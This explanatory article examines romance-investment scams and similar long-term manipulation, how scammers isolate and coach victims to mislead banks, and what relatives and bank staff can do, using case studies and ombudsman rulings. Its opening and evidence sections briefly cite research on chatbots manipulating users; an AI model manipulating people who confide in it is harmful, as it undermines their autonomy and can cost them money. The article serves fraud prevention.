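# How family, bank staff and other third parties interrupt long-term manipulation

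## What is long-horizon manipulation, and what can a third party do about it?

Long-horizon manipulation is deceptive or exploitative influence built up through repeated contact over weeks, months or years. Romance and investment scams are the most familiar examples. Recruitment into cults and violent movements often follows a similar course, and researchers are now asking whether chatbots can gain the same kind of hold over people who confide in them. A third party is anyone outside the relationship between manipulator and target who could notice the manipulation and act, such as a sister, a bank clerk, a pharmacist or a stranger on a forum. The losses are large but hard to measure. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) put reported scam losses in the United States at a record $15.9 billion and cited estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Both figures include quick frauds as well as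 slow ones.

### One case, from first message to last payment

In May 2023 Jackie Crenshaw, who managed breast imaging at a hospital in Connecticut, joined a dating site that a friend had suggested. The friend helped her set up the profile. Within days a man calling himself Brandon Miller wrote to her. He said he was a widower with a construction job and two young sons. Crenshaw tells the story most fully in *Jackie* (2025), an episode of the podcast Betrayal Weekly. He phoned almost every night, they prayed together, and when she worked late he had dinner sent to her door. He booked a restaurant for a first date and gave her money for a dress. Her older sister, the first outsider with a real chance to notice something, told her not to go in case he kidnapped her. Crenshaw cancelled, so "Brandon" didn't have to get out of the date himself, and her sister's warning had not touched on fraud.

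Crenshaw remembers that other relatives and friends who heard about Brandon were almost relieved she had found somebody. A few months in, he brought up cryptocurrency. A "broker" named Mike helped her open an account, and she put in $40,000 from her retirement savings. When the next statement showed around $100,000, she was alarmed and asked for her money back, but Brandon reassured her by saying he had added $60,000 of his own. She showed her returns to several people, who were impressed.

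Then a check for $100,000 arrived, signed by a woman in Florida whom Crenshaw had never heard of. Her best friend told her to take it to the police. The officers "blew me off", she told AARP, the American organisation for people over 50. She also called the bank that had issued the check, which confirmed that the account was legitimate. This was correct but didn't help, because the woman in Florida was another victim of the same fraud and was sending real money. The check was the best piece of evidence in the case, and both the police and the bank had now heard about it.

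Crenshaw cashed out a retirement account worth $419,000 after tax and borrowed $189,000 against her home. Her niece spoke to Brandon on the phone. Once or twice, friends told her outright that a man who would not show his face was running a scam. In June 2024, shortly before a birthday party that Brandon had promised to attend, an anonymous man called the local police to say that someone was defrauding her and that he felt sorry for her. When a detective called to ask if this was true, she said no and hung up. She then tried to log in to her investments and found the site down. That ended the manipulation, although Brandon later applied for loans and credit cards in her name. She had lost about $1 million, and AARP later reported that the police had neither made an arrest nor recovered any of the money.

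### What separates it from a quick fraud or an honest argument

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, offers workable distinctions between kinds of influence. Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion has open goals and gives reasons that the other person can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses that person's capacity to reason or wears it down. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one kind of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly removes options.

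Plenty of manipulation needs no lie. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics that include nagging, threatening to sulk or withdraw a friendship, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's. This matters because outsiders tend to look for a lie. *The Psychology of Scams*, a report by the British consumer group Which?, describes Kevin, a divorced man who asked his online girlfriend whether she was genuine. She told him he was making her cry. He felt guilty and eventually sent her £550 for a flight.

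A bad outcome doesn't prove manipulation either. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that rational persuasion can also lead to harm, for instance when people lack important information. A friend who sincerely recommends a terrible investment hasn't manipulated anyone. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm, the damage to someone's ability to decide for herself, from outcome harm, such as lost money. A relative who steps in before any money has moved is responding to process harm and has much less evidence to show.

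Long-horizon manipulation lasts longer than a one-off deception. Susan, who also appears in the Which? report, received a message from an unknown number claiming to be her daughter, who had dropped her phone down the toilet and needed £2,240 for a loan. Susan, who was nursing her father at the time, sent the money. She realised what had happened when the scammer asked for £3,100 more. The scam depended on haste. Nobody else had time to notice, and once Susan saw through the story, she had no relationship to give up. Crenshaw's friends had a year to notice, but by then they were arguing against someone she prayed with every night.

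Research on machines gives some support to the idea that repetition compounds the effect of manipulation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that repeated exposure to manipulative chatbot messages was associated with lower rates of recovery, though this is weak evidence about a year-long romance. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, says that the risk is greatest in long-term interaction but that one brief encounter can also shape decisions that are hard to undo.

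### The usual course

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws largely on interviews with people who had worked inside scam compounds. It divides these frauds into three stages called Hook, Line and Sinker. In general terms, these are contact and selection, building trust, and extraction.

Scammers can contact many people with little effort by sending "wrong number" texts or setting up dating profiles in bulk. In the first few conversations, they collect a target's age, job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. They use the answers to screen out people with little money, and they also drop those who rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. They then steer the promising targets to an encrypted app, away from the platform's moderators. So when a relative hears about the new friend a month later, the target is someone the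 scammer chose partly for a lack of scepticism.

The operator cultivates the target over weeks or months. He becomes part of her daily routine, mirrors her interests, and presents himself as rich and self-made. He brings up investing gradually, as a kind of mentorship.

Extraction begins with small sums and visible gains, often including a real withdrawal, so that the platform appears to work. Larger and more urgent requests follow. When the target tries to withdraw money, the scammer demands fees, which become a new source of income, or the platform shows an error. The British Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on complaints against banks, describes an example in *DRN-5747434*. A man it calls Mr S began messaging a woman in April 2024. From one of his accounts, he moved £250 towards the investment on 15 May and £7,000 five days later. Nothing more left that account until February 2025,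 when he made five transfers in five days, totalling £4,950, after hearing that he could withdraw his profits if he first paid release fees. The romance continued throughout, which shows that cultivation can continue during extraction.

A cult or violent movement may be less interested in a person's money than in gaining their loyalty or unpaid work, or in getting them to break with their family or carry out an attack.

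### What someone outside can do

A third party has to notice the manipulation before they can interrupt it, and no single outsider sees everything. Friends hear about the boyfriend but may never see a bank statement. A bank sees the payment, but often only the first in a chain of transfers. Mr S, for example, was transferring money to another account in his own name, and the cryptocurrency purchases happened later in the chain.

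The outsider can then supply an independent view. In a brief for prosecutors, West (2024) describes a woman who finally told her family about her investments, and it became clear to everyone that she had lost over $130,000 to a fraud. Her relatives had not spent months hearing the fraudster's story. She had also run out of money and patience by then, so she put up little resistance to their view, though she might have rejected it three months earlier.

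Third parties can easily lose their independence, and anyone whose only information comes from the manipulator is a second target. In another ombudsman case, *DRN 5102058*, a man who had already put in £75,000 asked his parents for help with a bigger opportunity. They spoke to the scammer, found him convincing, and moved £500,000 into their son's accounts for the investment. Crenshaw's niece had also talked to Brandon.

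Delay helps most just before the target does something they cannot reverse, such as sending cryptocurrency or signing over a house. A hold, meaning a temporary block on a suspect payment, forces that delay. In *DRN 6012148*, Santander stopped a customer's payments in October 2022 and called him into a branch to talk to staff and police, but he had already sent £16,500. Without a hold, the target can ignore a warning. In ABC15's *An 87-year-old Mesa woman lost $500,000 to an online romance scammer*, the Arizona woman says her bank tried to stop her before she sent a cashier's check for that amount to a man she had met online, but she would not listen. A detective later traced the money and recovered nearly $200,000, so a sent payment can sometimes be partly reversed.

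Remaining available may be the one of the four functions that outsiders most often fail at. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes interviews with almost five dozen victims, many of whom had met ridicule and stigma from friends and family. Fear of ridicule starts early. Francesca, who lost £5,000 and appears in the Which? report, hid her online relationship from her family because she expected her son to call her desperate. Remaining available after the loss also matters, because other fraudsters pursue people who have already paid. A widower in the Mendoza article lost $800,000 and then heard from a new scammer who offered to recover it for a fee.

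| | Relative or friend | Bank clerk | Stranger online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes, if the person talks or behaves differently | Yes, for an unusual payment; rarely for the relationship behind it | Only if the person posts about it, or if the stranger has inside knowledge |
| Independent view | Yes, unless the manipulator has won them over too | Yes, though it rests on what the customer tells them | Yes, but the target has little reason to trust it |
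| Delay | By persuasion, unless they share control of the money | Yes, within the bank's rules and the law | Almost never |
| Remain available | Yes | Barely; the next visit may fall to a colleague | Seldom, outside a standing support group |

The bank clerk is a gatekeeper, someone whose job puts them where money or goods change hands. Of the third parties in the table, only the clerk can dependably slow or stop a transaction. The relative is the only one likely to still be around in a year. Neither can do much of the other's work, and in Crenshaw's case nobody compared the friend's suspicion with the bank's records.

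Contacting the manipulator directly occasionally works. In January 2021, the brother of Katie, a woman in the Which? report, learned that she had an online boyfriend and messaged him. The man blocked Katie, and she realised it was a scam. She had already sent £4,000. This fits Gressel and colleagues' finding that operators drop difficult targets, but it is one case, and a scammer close to a large payment has good reason to stay and argue.

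### Scams, cults and violent movements

People compare these three because they follow such a similar course. A stranger offers warmth at a lonely moment, the new relationship crowds out older ones, the demands grow, and each sacrifice makes the next harder to refuse. They also feel alike to families, who hear a relative repeating unfamiliar phrases.

The comparison is weak where a third party would most like to use it, in proving that the person has been deceived. Brandon did not exist, and a reverse image search, a video call or a detective could in principle have shown that. A convert to a religious group or a political cause may know exactly what the group wants and agree with it, and the recruiter may be sincere. No document can settle whether the convert is being manipulated. Adults are entitled to beliefs that appal their parents, so an outsider needs a better justification for interfering,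 unless violence or confinement is likely. The goals also differ, since a bank wants to keep the money where it is, whereas a family may want a son to leave the group, or only to keep phoning home.

Some scam victims stay attached to the scammer even when they know or suspect part of the truth. *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) follows Jean Booth, who spent eight months writing to a man she had never met or spoken to. Part of her knew he would not come. Mr S came to accept that his investment was a fraud and complained to his banks, but he was still in touch with the woman who had led him into it. He thought she was a victim too. Learning the truth is only a first step for people in that position, because they still have to give up the relationship.

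### How to read the evidence

Institutions often publish how much money they have saved. IBTimes UK's *66-Year-Old Secretly Wired $200,000 to Scammers Chasing $7 Million Promise* reports that an FBI scheme for freezing transfers stopped more than $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts in 2025, or 58 per cent. The scheme's entire caseload was equal to less than 6 per cent of that year's reported losses to internet crime, which were about $20.9 billion. Figures for losses "prevented" at a bank counter are less reliable than figures for frozen transfers, which at least count money that somebody tried to steal. The bank figures can include legitimate payments, customers who would have backed out anyway, and customers who went home and paid through a different bank. Separating these cases from real prevention requires a control group of similar customers whom the staff did not question.

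Most of the detail about how manipulation feels and where outsiders fail comes from retrospective interviews. Which? commissioned 20 interviews with victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the fraudster deceives the victim into making the bank transfer personally. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims of romance-investment scams. Everyone in the Which? sample had lost at least £500, so it would exclude a woman whose sister talked her out of the scam in the first week, before she lost any money. Interviews with such samples can therefore show how an intervention fails but not how often.

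Memory is a further problem, and accounts of the Crenshaw case differ on when the Florida check came. AARP puts it six weeks into the relationship, after she had invested $40,000, while the podcast puts it after the $419,000. A competent answer at the police desk might have saved nearly all her money if AARP is right, but almost half was already gone if the podcast is. The dated timeline in Hindustan Times' *A Connecticut woman says she lost about $900,000* has her reporting the check in 2023 and sending most of the money later. The official account, the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong and AARP Launch PSA Combatting Online Exploitation* (2026), also puts a year between her report and the anonymous call, although it has her borrowing against her home before the check came. The earlier date looks more likely.

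Ombudsman decisions are better documented, because the ombudsman can listen to the recorded calls. The ombudsman also asks the right question, which is whether a better intervention would have changed anything. One bank's agent asked Mr S few probing questions, and another bank's agent questioned him thoroughly. He misled both, and the ombudsman concluded that tougher questioning would not have saved him. *DRN 5660370* reaches much the same conclusion about a Mrs O. These are judgements on the balance of probabilities about people who had already lost money. Customers who were saved by questioning have no reason to complain, so the decisions will understate how well it works.

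Before-and-after comparisons of losses are misleading when something else changes at the same time as the new measure. Reported APP cases in Britain rose by 22 per cent between 2019 and 2020, as Which? notes, and the pandemic may explain part of the rise. Any safeguard that a bank introduced at the end of 2019 would have looked like a failure. A useless measure can also look effective, because banks tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is often milder whatever they do.

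Randomized trials avoid this by letting chance decide who gets the intervention, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck, but the trials are less realistic. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which had 10,101 participants, a control group read slanted information cards instead of chatting with a slanted AI model, so the researchers could measure what the conversation added. However, the conversation could be as short as five exchanges, and the researchers could not ethically cause anyone real harm. The same limit applies to tests of third-party intervention. A bank can randomly vary which warning its customers see, but it cannot identify people it believes are being defrauded and leave half of them alone to see what happens.

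## How do manipulators isolate people, and do social ties protect?

An outsider's view helps only if the target hears it and gives it some weight. A manipulator can therefore reduce the target's contact with outsiders or get the target to discount what they say. Abusive partners often do both. Coercive control, a criminal offence in England and Wales since 2015, is a pattern of behaviour that makes a partner dependent, usually by cutting her off from other people and regulating her daily life.

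Elisabeth Carter, a criminologist and forensic linguist at Kingston University, compares that pattern with romance fraudsters' messages. Her *Inside Romance Frauds* analyses six months of WhatsApp messages between a woman she calls Mandy and "Avery", a supposed boxing promoter who took £60,000 from Mandy. Her book *The Language of Romance Crimes* (2024) draws on 71 extracts from 30 cases.

### How manipulators cut people off

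The fraudsters in Carter's extracts tend to ask for secrecy indirectly, because an outright order to tell nobody would alarm most people. "Dan" told a woman that he hadn't mentioned a work contract to his mother and sister, in case they started making demands on him. He didn't ask her to keep anything secret, but if she later kept quiet about a loan, she would only be doing what he had done. "Emmanuel" told a woman called Donna that he had spoken to his cousin in confidence, since neither of them wanted people to "meddle". In the same message he urged her to share the happy news of the wedding with her mother. This kind of secrecy is selective, so a mother who has heard about the wedding may well assume that nothing is being kept from her.

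Moving to a private channel avoids a dating site's moderators and, as Carter notes, lets the fraudster reach the target at any hour. One fraudster, Dan, prepared for the move by warning Peggy, who had joined the site three days earlier, that there were lots of "weirdos on there". Carter points out that he wrote "there" rather than "here", as if the two of them had already left.

Manipulators can also isolate a person without any argument, by filling their time. Mandy and Avery exchanged over 14,000 messages in six months, or more than 70 a day. Another pair in the book, Roger and "Camilla", exchanged over 88,000 in eleven months, or more than 250 a day. Letters can fill a person's time too. In Consumer Friend's podcast *The power of language* (2024), Louise Baxter, who has worked with scam victims in British trading standards, recalls visiting homes where the victim had set up a full desk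 for answering scam letters. Answering them had become a daily task, like an office job, and the criminals had become a kind of companionship. Baxter worries that a relative who throws the letters away and puts nothing in their place leaves a lonely person with little to do. Carter adds in the same conversation that such people may look for contact somewhere just as bad.

Of the methods manipulators use to isolate people, Mandy's case best documents discrediting relatives in advance. After sending Avery £6,000, she told her family and friends, who were horrified, and she wrote to him that she would not send another penny. He replied within two minutes that he had told her many times that friends are jealous and say things that break up relationships, and that if she listened to them she would end up lonely forever. Two days later he described himself as the only man who loved her and wanted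 to marry her. She eventually lost £60,000, about £54,000 of it after her family and friends had objected.

The last method is to give the person a new social circle to replace the old one. Emmanuel's cousin was "so delighted" about the couple that she offered to organise the wedding, which gave Donna a prospective in-law who approved of everything. In a scam, one operator can invent everyone in the new circle, whereas a cult provides real friends. Members of the Unification Church in 1970s California surrounded visitors with affection and company from morning to night, a practice that became known as love bombing. Someone who leaves such a group loses people who may sincerely care about them.

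On the podcast Carter calls the likeness to domestic abuse and coercive control her major finding. *Understanding romance fraud* (Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards, 2018) had already adapted the concept of psychological abuse from research on domestic violence. The comparison explains why "just stop replying" is poor advice. It is limited, though, because a violent husband can take the car keys or stand in the doorway, whereas a fraudster on another continent depends on the target's cooperation. Avery couldn't stop Mandy talking to her friends, so he had to try to change how she interpreted what they said.

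Carter's material also doesn't include genuine courtships for comparison. New couples text constantly, share secrets and leave dating sites too, and much of her argument is that fraud succeeds because it looks ordinary. Her extracts show how isolation works within fraudulent relationships, but a worried relative can't treat any one of these habits as proof of fraud.

### Why discrediting friends in advance works

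Mandy had known her friends and family for 20 to 60 years, which should have counted for a lot. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how Avery's warning could cancel it.

Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that her partner is genuine, which is odds of 9 to 1. A friend then tells her that he sounds like a fraud. How much this should change her mind depends on how much more likely the friend is to express doubt if the man is a fraud than if he is genuine. If friends voice doubts about 80 per cent of fraudsters and 20 per cent of genuine partners, doubt is four times as likely when the man is a fraud. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a belief in the light of evidence, she divides her odds by four, which gives 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. If a second friend independently comes to the same view, she divides by four again, which gives 9 to 16, or 36 per cent, and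 she now thinks that he is probably a fraud.

Now suppose he has taught her to expect jealousy from her friends whether or not he is genuine. She thinks they would voice doubts about 80 per cent of genuine partners as well. The ratio is now one, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and her confidence stays at 90 per cent, however many friends voice doubts.

| What she believes about friends who doubt him (illustrative) | Confidence after one doubt | After two independent doubts |
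|---|---|---|
| Four times likelier to doubt a fraud | 69% | 36% |
| One and a half times likelier to doubt a fraud | 86% | 80% |
| Equally likely to doubt a fraud or a genuine partner | 90% | 90% |
| Twice as likely to doubt a genuine partner, out of envy | 95% | 97% |

The second row shows that the manipulator doesn't have to destroy her trust in her friends' motives. If he only weakens it, two warnings that would otherwise have ended the relationship leave her 80 per cent sure of him. In the bottom row, the warnings make her more sure of him, because she has come to believe that friends resent real happiness in particular, so she takes each objection as a sign that hers is real.

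Nobody does this calculation explicitly, and Mandy at first sided with her friends. Still, the arithmetic supports Carter's claim that victims make decisions that feel reasonable to them. The woman in the example weighs the evidence correctly, but she starts from a mistaken belief about her friends. The manipulator planted it months earlier, when no money was at stake and she had little reason to examine it.

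The calculation also shows why many relatives raising the same doubt can achieve so little. If the second friend is only repeating what the first one told her, their doubts count as one, and the woman should stop at 69 per cent even if she trusts them both completely. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives is better. If the partner's photographs turn out to belong to a dentist in another city, a friend's jealousy can't explain that.

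### Do people with more ties lose less?

If isolation helps manipulators, people with company and someone to consult should come to less harm. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of this. It reports a survey by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation (set up by the American brokerage industry's regulator), the BBB Institute for Marketplace Trust and the Stanford Center on Longevity. The researchers invited more than 90,000 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, and 1,408 gave usable answers. Of these, 47 per cent had not engaged with the scammer, 30 per cent had engaged but lost nothing, and 23 per cent had lost money.

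People who lost money were lonelier, averaging 4.5 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, compared with 4.0 for the others. Among people who engaged with the offer, those who didn't discuss it with anyone were more likely to lose money, whether they had nobody to talk to or chose not to. This could mean that talking to someone protects people, or that people who are already suspicious are more likely to ask a friend about the offer.

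The sample does not represent long-term manipulation well, because most respondents had encountered quick frauds, such as fake tech support, bogus tax demands and phishing, and only 23 reported an investment scam. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people invited were included in the results.

A fifth of the survey respondents who engaged said that an organisation, such as a bank or a money-transfer company, had tried to intervene, and 51 per cent of this group avoided losing money. DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, but about 57 per cent of everyone who engaged (30 out of every 53) avoided a loss, with or without an intervention. The lower figure doesn't mean that interventions backfire, because staff usually step in when somebody is already at the counter with the money, but it also can't show how many people the staff saved from a loss.

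A second study, *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024), surveyed a group that is much harder to reach. Postal inspectors had intercepted envelopes of money sent to fraudsters, and the researchers wrote to the addresses the envelopes came from. The analysis covered 823 people aged 60 or over, with an average age of nearly 78. They were asked about five kinds of fraud, including romance and family-impersonation scams, and reported paying an average of 7.6 times in the past year.

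Loneliness was again associated with more fraud, with 46 per cent more incidents for each extra point on a scale from 1 to 3. A full point is half of that scale. A difference of one standard deviation, which is more typical between two respondents, corresponds to roughly a quarter more incidents. The three loneliness questions were the same as in 2019, so if scores were similarly spread in both samples, the half-point gap in the earlier survey was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

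Company itself did much less to protect people. DeLiema and colleagues had predicted fewer incidents among people who lived with others, saw friends and family often, or asked people they trusted for financial advice. Living with others made almost no difference (2 per cent more incidents, 95 per cent confidence interval from 18 per cent fewer to 26 per cent more). Each step up in contact was associated with 6 per cent fewer incidents, but the interval ran from 15 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more. Seeking advice was associated with 10 per cent more incidents. In a smaller analysis that excluded people with missing answers, the increase was 14 per cent and statistically significant.

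This evidence weakens the simple theory that company protects people, but doesn't refute it. Everyone in the study lived at an address from which someone had already sent money to a fraudster, so the sample leaves out anyone whose family stopped the first payment. The model also held loneliness constant, so if regular visits protect people by making them less lonely, that benefit would appear in the estimate for loneliness rather than the one for visits. People may also start asking their children for advice about money because they have been cheated repeatedly. DeLiema and colleagues suggest another explanation, that victims see friends and relatives but don't mention the offers, perhaps because the scammer has told them not to.

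Frequency of contact is a crude measure of what a friend provides. Noriega-Makarskyy (2025) notes in *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability and Social Connectedness in Middle-Aged and Older Adults* that earlier research suggested social embeddedness was protective, but did not make clear whether the protection came from close relationships or from having many different social roles. Mandy had close friends and spoke to them frankly, but she still lost most of her money after they objected.

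Some researchers measure susceptibility instead of losses, partly because older victims often don't report fraud. Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults*, designed a test in which 720 Americans aged 60 and over rated the credibility of six scam scenarios from 1 to 10. Gimm and Beach (2020), in *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability and Social Isolation in Older Adults*, used the same ratings with 528 participants, of whom 12.5 per cent, about 66 people, were socially isolated. The scenarios include a sweepstake, a telemarketing call and a health product. Because they all involve offers from strangers, the test is of little use for predicting who would send money to a fiancé after six months of correspondence.

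### Isolation before, during and after

Loneliness and fraud could be linked in several ways. Lonely people may be easier to recruit. The manipulator may isolate the victim, as Avery tried to do with a woman who had plenty of friends. Victims may also withdraw afterwards because they are ashamed of losing money. In the 2019 survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 36 per cent of those who had lost money agreed that fraud victims are gullible, and people who think that about themselves have a reason to avoid company. Both of DeLiema's studies measured loneliness only after the frauds, so neither shows whether it began before, during or after them.

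Studies that follow people over time give better evidence of whether loneliness comes before fraud. In *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (2013), Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues used the Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey that returns to the same people every two years. They tested whether earlier measures of depression and social needs predicted later reports of fraud. Of the people with the most depression and the least fulfilled social needs, 14 per cent reported fraud, against 4.1 per cent of everyone else. Although most of the vulnerable group reported no fraud, the difference is large, and because depression and social needs were measured first, it counts against the view that loneliness is only a consequence of fraud.

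*Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* summarises two later analyses of the same survey, one of about 31,000 participants and one of 4,661, in which between 4 and 5 per cent were fraud victims. Both linked depression to fraud, but the larger one found that victims had less education than others, while the smaller one found that they had more. Depression therefore looks like a more consistent predictor than education, but people with depression may still have close family around them. Bereavement or illness can also leave someone depressed, living alone and making bad financial decisions at the same time.

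On this evidence, being lonely before a manipulator appears probably raises the risk somewhat. The studies provide much less evidence about the isolation that the manipulator creates. To measure it, researchers would have to record people's friendships before the first message and again during the scam, when the target still believes the manipulator and has good reason to keep quiet.

### When a friend is the way in

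Scammers can also exploit a victim's trust in someone close to them. Lyla, another victim in the Which? interviews, regularly talked about money with her sister. A scammer hacked her sister's number and used it to send Lyla messages about an investment, with screenshots showing profits. Lyla was sceptical but eventually sent £3,000. She discovered the scam several weeks later, when she saw her sister in person and asked about the investment.

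Sometimes the exploiter is a relative. *Examining Health and Wealth Correlates of Perceived Financial Vulnerability* cites a survey in which 5.2 per cent of older adults had been financially exploited in the previous year, and in 60 per cent of those cases a family member had misused the money. Involving the family more closely could have made matters worse for those victims.

In affinity fraud, the swindler works through a community whose members already trust one another, such as a church or an immigrant association. He may belong to it, or may win over a respected member who then brings in the rest. Bernard Madoff, whose fraud collapsed in 2008, drew many of his investors from Jewish charities and social circles in New York and Florida. He ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. For years, people who asked for their money back received it, and they told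 their friends so in good faith.

The odds calculation also applies here, in the opposite direction. A friend would say "I took money out last year without any trouble" about either an honest fund or a Ponzi scheme that hasn't yet collapsed, so the report should hardly change anyone's mind. But suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an undecided man starts at odds of 1 to 1 and treats each such report as three times likelier if the fund is honest. After hearing from three friends, his odds are 27 to 1, and he is 96 per cent sure the fund is honest. He has followed the consumer advice to consult people he trusts before investing, and it has made him more confident in a fraud. An accountant from outside the community who asks where the returns come from would help him more than all three friends.

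Recruitment into religious movements follows a similar pattern. In *Networks of Faith* (1980), the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge argued that people join cults and sects largely through friends and relatives who already belong. They cited figures from Mormon missionaries in Washington State. When the missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about one approach in a thousand led to a conversion. When the first contact took place in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half did. This difference overstates the effect of friendship itself, since members are likely to invite people who have already shown an interest, but such selection could not plausibly explain all of a five-hundredfold gap. Conversion to Mormonism also need not involve any manipulation.

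Stark had reached a related conclusion in the 1960s, when he and John Lofland studied an early American group of followers of Sun Myung Moon, the founder of the Unification Church. The people who joined had formed strong bonds with members and tended to have weak or distant ties to anyone who might have objected. A recruit with many friends can therefore still be isolated, because everyone she might ask for a second opinion already belongs to the group.

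## How do scammers coach victims to deceive banks and relatives?

Even a victim who has stopped listening to friends may have to explain a large payment to a bank. Scammers prepare for this by coaching victims, which means telling them what to say to bank staff, relatives or police. If the coaching works, the bank is questioning a customer who sincerely believes that misleading it is right.

### The script and the reason for using it

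The scammer begins by predicting what the bank will ask. Fraudsters often know in some detail how banks' controls work, according to *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Banks also ask everyone much the same questions. The scammer then gives the victim a cover story, usually something ordinary like a builder's bill.

*Would I lie to you?*, a warning that the Australian bank ANZ issued in August 2026, describes criminals who spend days or weeks coaching customers on what to tell bank staff. Staff try to detect whether someone else is involved in the investment, so in cryptocurrency scams the criminals may tell the customer to say that nobody is helping her and that she has done her own research.

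Most people need a reason before they will lie to their bank, so scammers supply one. ANZ has come across scammers telling customers that "the bank doesn't want you to make money with crypto". This also explains away the bank's objections before the customer hears them, much as Avery told Mandy that her friends were jealous.

Some scammers stay on the line while the victim talks to the bank. Vicki, who has worked for ANZ for over fifteen years, describes customers who come into branches with headphones in, or a phone tucked into a pocket, and receive instructions as they speak.

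### Mr A and his builder

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5892698* describes four recorded calls involving a coached customer, Mr A, who was over 80 and had recently been ill. A scammer claimed to be investigating fraud inside the Co-operative Bank, where Mr A had his account, and asked him to make payments that would trap the culprit. The scammer said the bank would return the money afterwards and told him to tell nobody, in case he compromised the investigation. If Mr A believed the culprit worked at the bank, lying to its staff would have seemed sensible to him.

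Mr A tried to send £9,633 on 29 July 2024 and £2,380 the next day. Co-op put both payments on hold and spoke to him. On every call he said he was paying his builder for work on his home. He could describe the work and explain how he had found the builder, how he had received the invoices and why there were two payments.

Bank staff told the victim that he had to answer honestly and that they might not be able to recover money sent to a scammer. On each call they also asked whether anyone had told him "to lie to us today or coached on what to say". They gave the example of someone posing as the police or the bank and telling a customer to move money to a safe account, which was close to what was happening to him. He said no each time while the scammer listened.

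The scammer seems not to have prepared Mr A for one question. When an adviser asked about the invoice, the call ended abruptly. The ombudsman listened to the recording and presumed that the scammer had ended the call to tell Mr A what to say. To the adviser, it would have sounded like a dropped line, and Mr A answered persuasively when he rang back.

Co-op also imposed a 24-hour delay on at least one payment, but Mr A asked staff to push it through because he wanted to pay his bills. He later argued that the bank should have made him come into a branch. The ombudsman disagreed, because by then Mr A's answers had removed any concern that would have justified it. This is fair to the staff, but a bank that only sends customers to a branch when they sound doubtful on the phone will miss the ones whom scammers have coached best.

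A branch visit can also fail to expose a scam. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5779387*, Ms L was borrowing to pay into a fake investment in early 2024. Co-op staff grew uneasy about her fourth payment and asked why a lender had sent the loan to her Co-op account when she was about to move it elsewhere. She replied that she'd had the account so long that she used it automatically. They sent her to a branch with the papers for the loan, which was real, and the staff there were satisfied. She had told Co-op that the loan was for home improvements, as the scammer had instructed, and the ombudsman thought she had probably misled the lenders as well.

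### What the Which? interviews add

The recordings show what customers said to the bank, while the Which? interviews give more detail on what scammers said to victims. In July and August 2022, researchers held 90-minute interviews with 20 victims, five each of impersonation, investment, purchase and romance scams.

Ruth, who lost £9,000, believed she was talking to her bank's fraud department. The scammer described each payment screen before it appeared and told her what to press, including on the fraud warning, which he said they needed to "override". Bella's scammers told her not to mention cryptocurrency in the payment reference, saying that some countries hadn't yet legalised trading in it.

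Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, sent £1,000 in instalments. Her scammer said this would stop a hacker from noticing, but it also kept her within the bank's transfer limits. He told her that the bank would show a warning and that he would remove it for the next instalment. No warning appeared the next time because she had already paid that recipient once, but she took this as evidence that he controlled her account and believed him more.

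Which? describes these three people as having been steered past their banks' checks. The 20 interviews show that coaching occurs in more than one kind of scam, but like other interviews with victims, they can't show how common it is. The sample was not random, because a recruitment agency filled quotas from its own pool of people willing to take part in research. Even if it had been random and these three were the only ones coached, the true share among all victims could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent.

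### Why an on-screen question fails, and what staff can ask instead

Many banking apps ask customers to choose the purpose of a payment from a list, and then show a matching warning. This can help someone who answers truthfully, but a customer coached to select "building work" sees a warning about builders, or none at all. The scammer can learn the options in advance by opening an account, and a fixed menu gives the bank no way to follow up an odd answer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5785028*, the ombudsman observed that a bank can warn only about the risks its questions reveal.

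That case concerned Miss J, whose scammer had her paying "deposits" to a fake job platform. Bank of Scotland blocked a payment on 23 July 2024 and asked her to visit a branch, where she said she was helping a family friend. But she was transferring the money to accounts in her own name, so staff could have asked why a friend's money was going there. The ombudsman agreed that the bank should have asked better questions, but thought she would have kept up the deception, which is a reasonable guess.

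An open question, such as "How did this payment come about?", at least makes the customer give an explanation instead of picking one from a list. Staff can then ask for details the scammer may not have supplied. The FCA found a victim who had made 15 international payments totalling £190,000 at a branch, supposedly to buy property. Nobody had asked for documents or queried why the receiving accounts were in different names. Another firm relied heavily on standard scripts in its chat service and did badly in nearly all the cases the FCA examined.

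A detailed explanation isn't necessarily true, as the cases of Mr A and Ms L showed. Documents don't prove it either, since one victim in the FCA's review gave the bank fabricated ones. Staff do better with a detail they can check themselves, for instance by ringing the builder on a publicly listed number. In a branch, they can also ask the customer to hang up and take out the headphones first.

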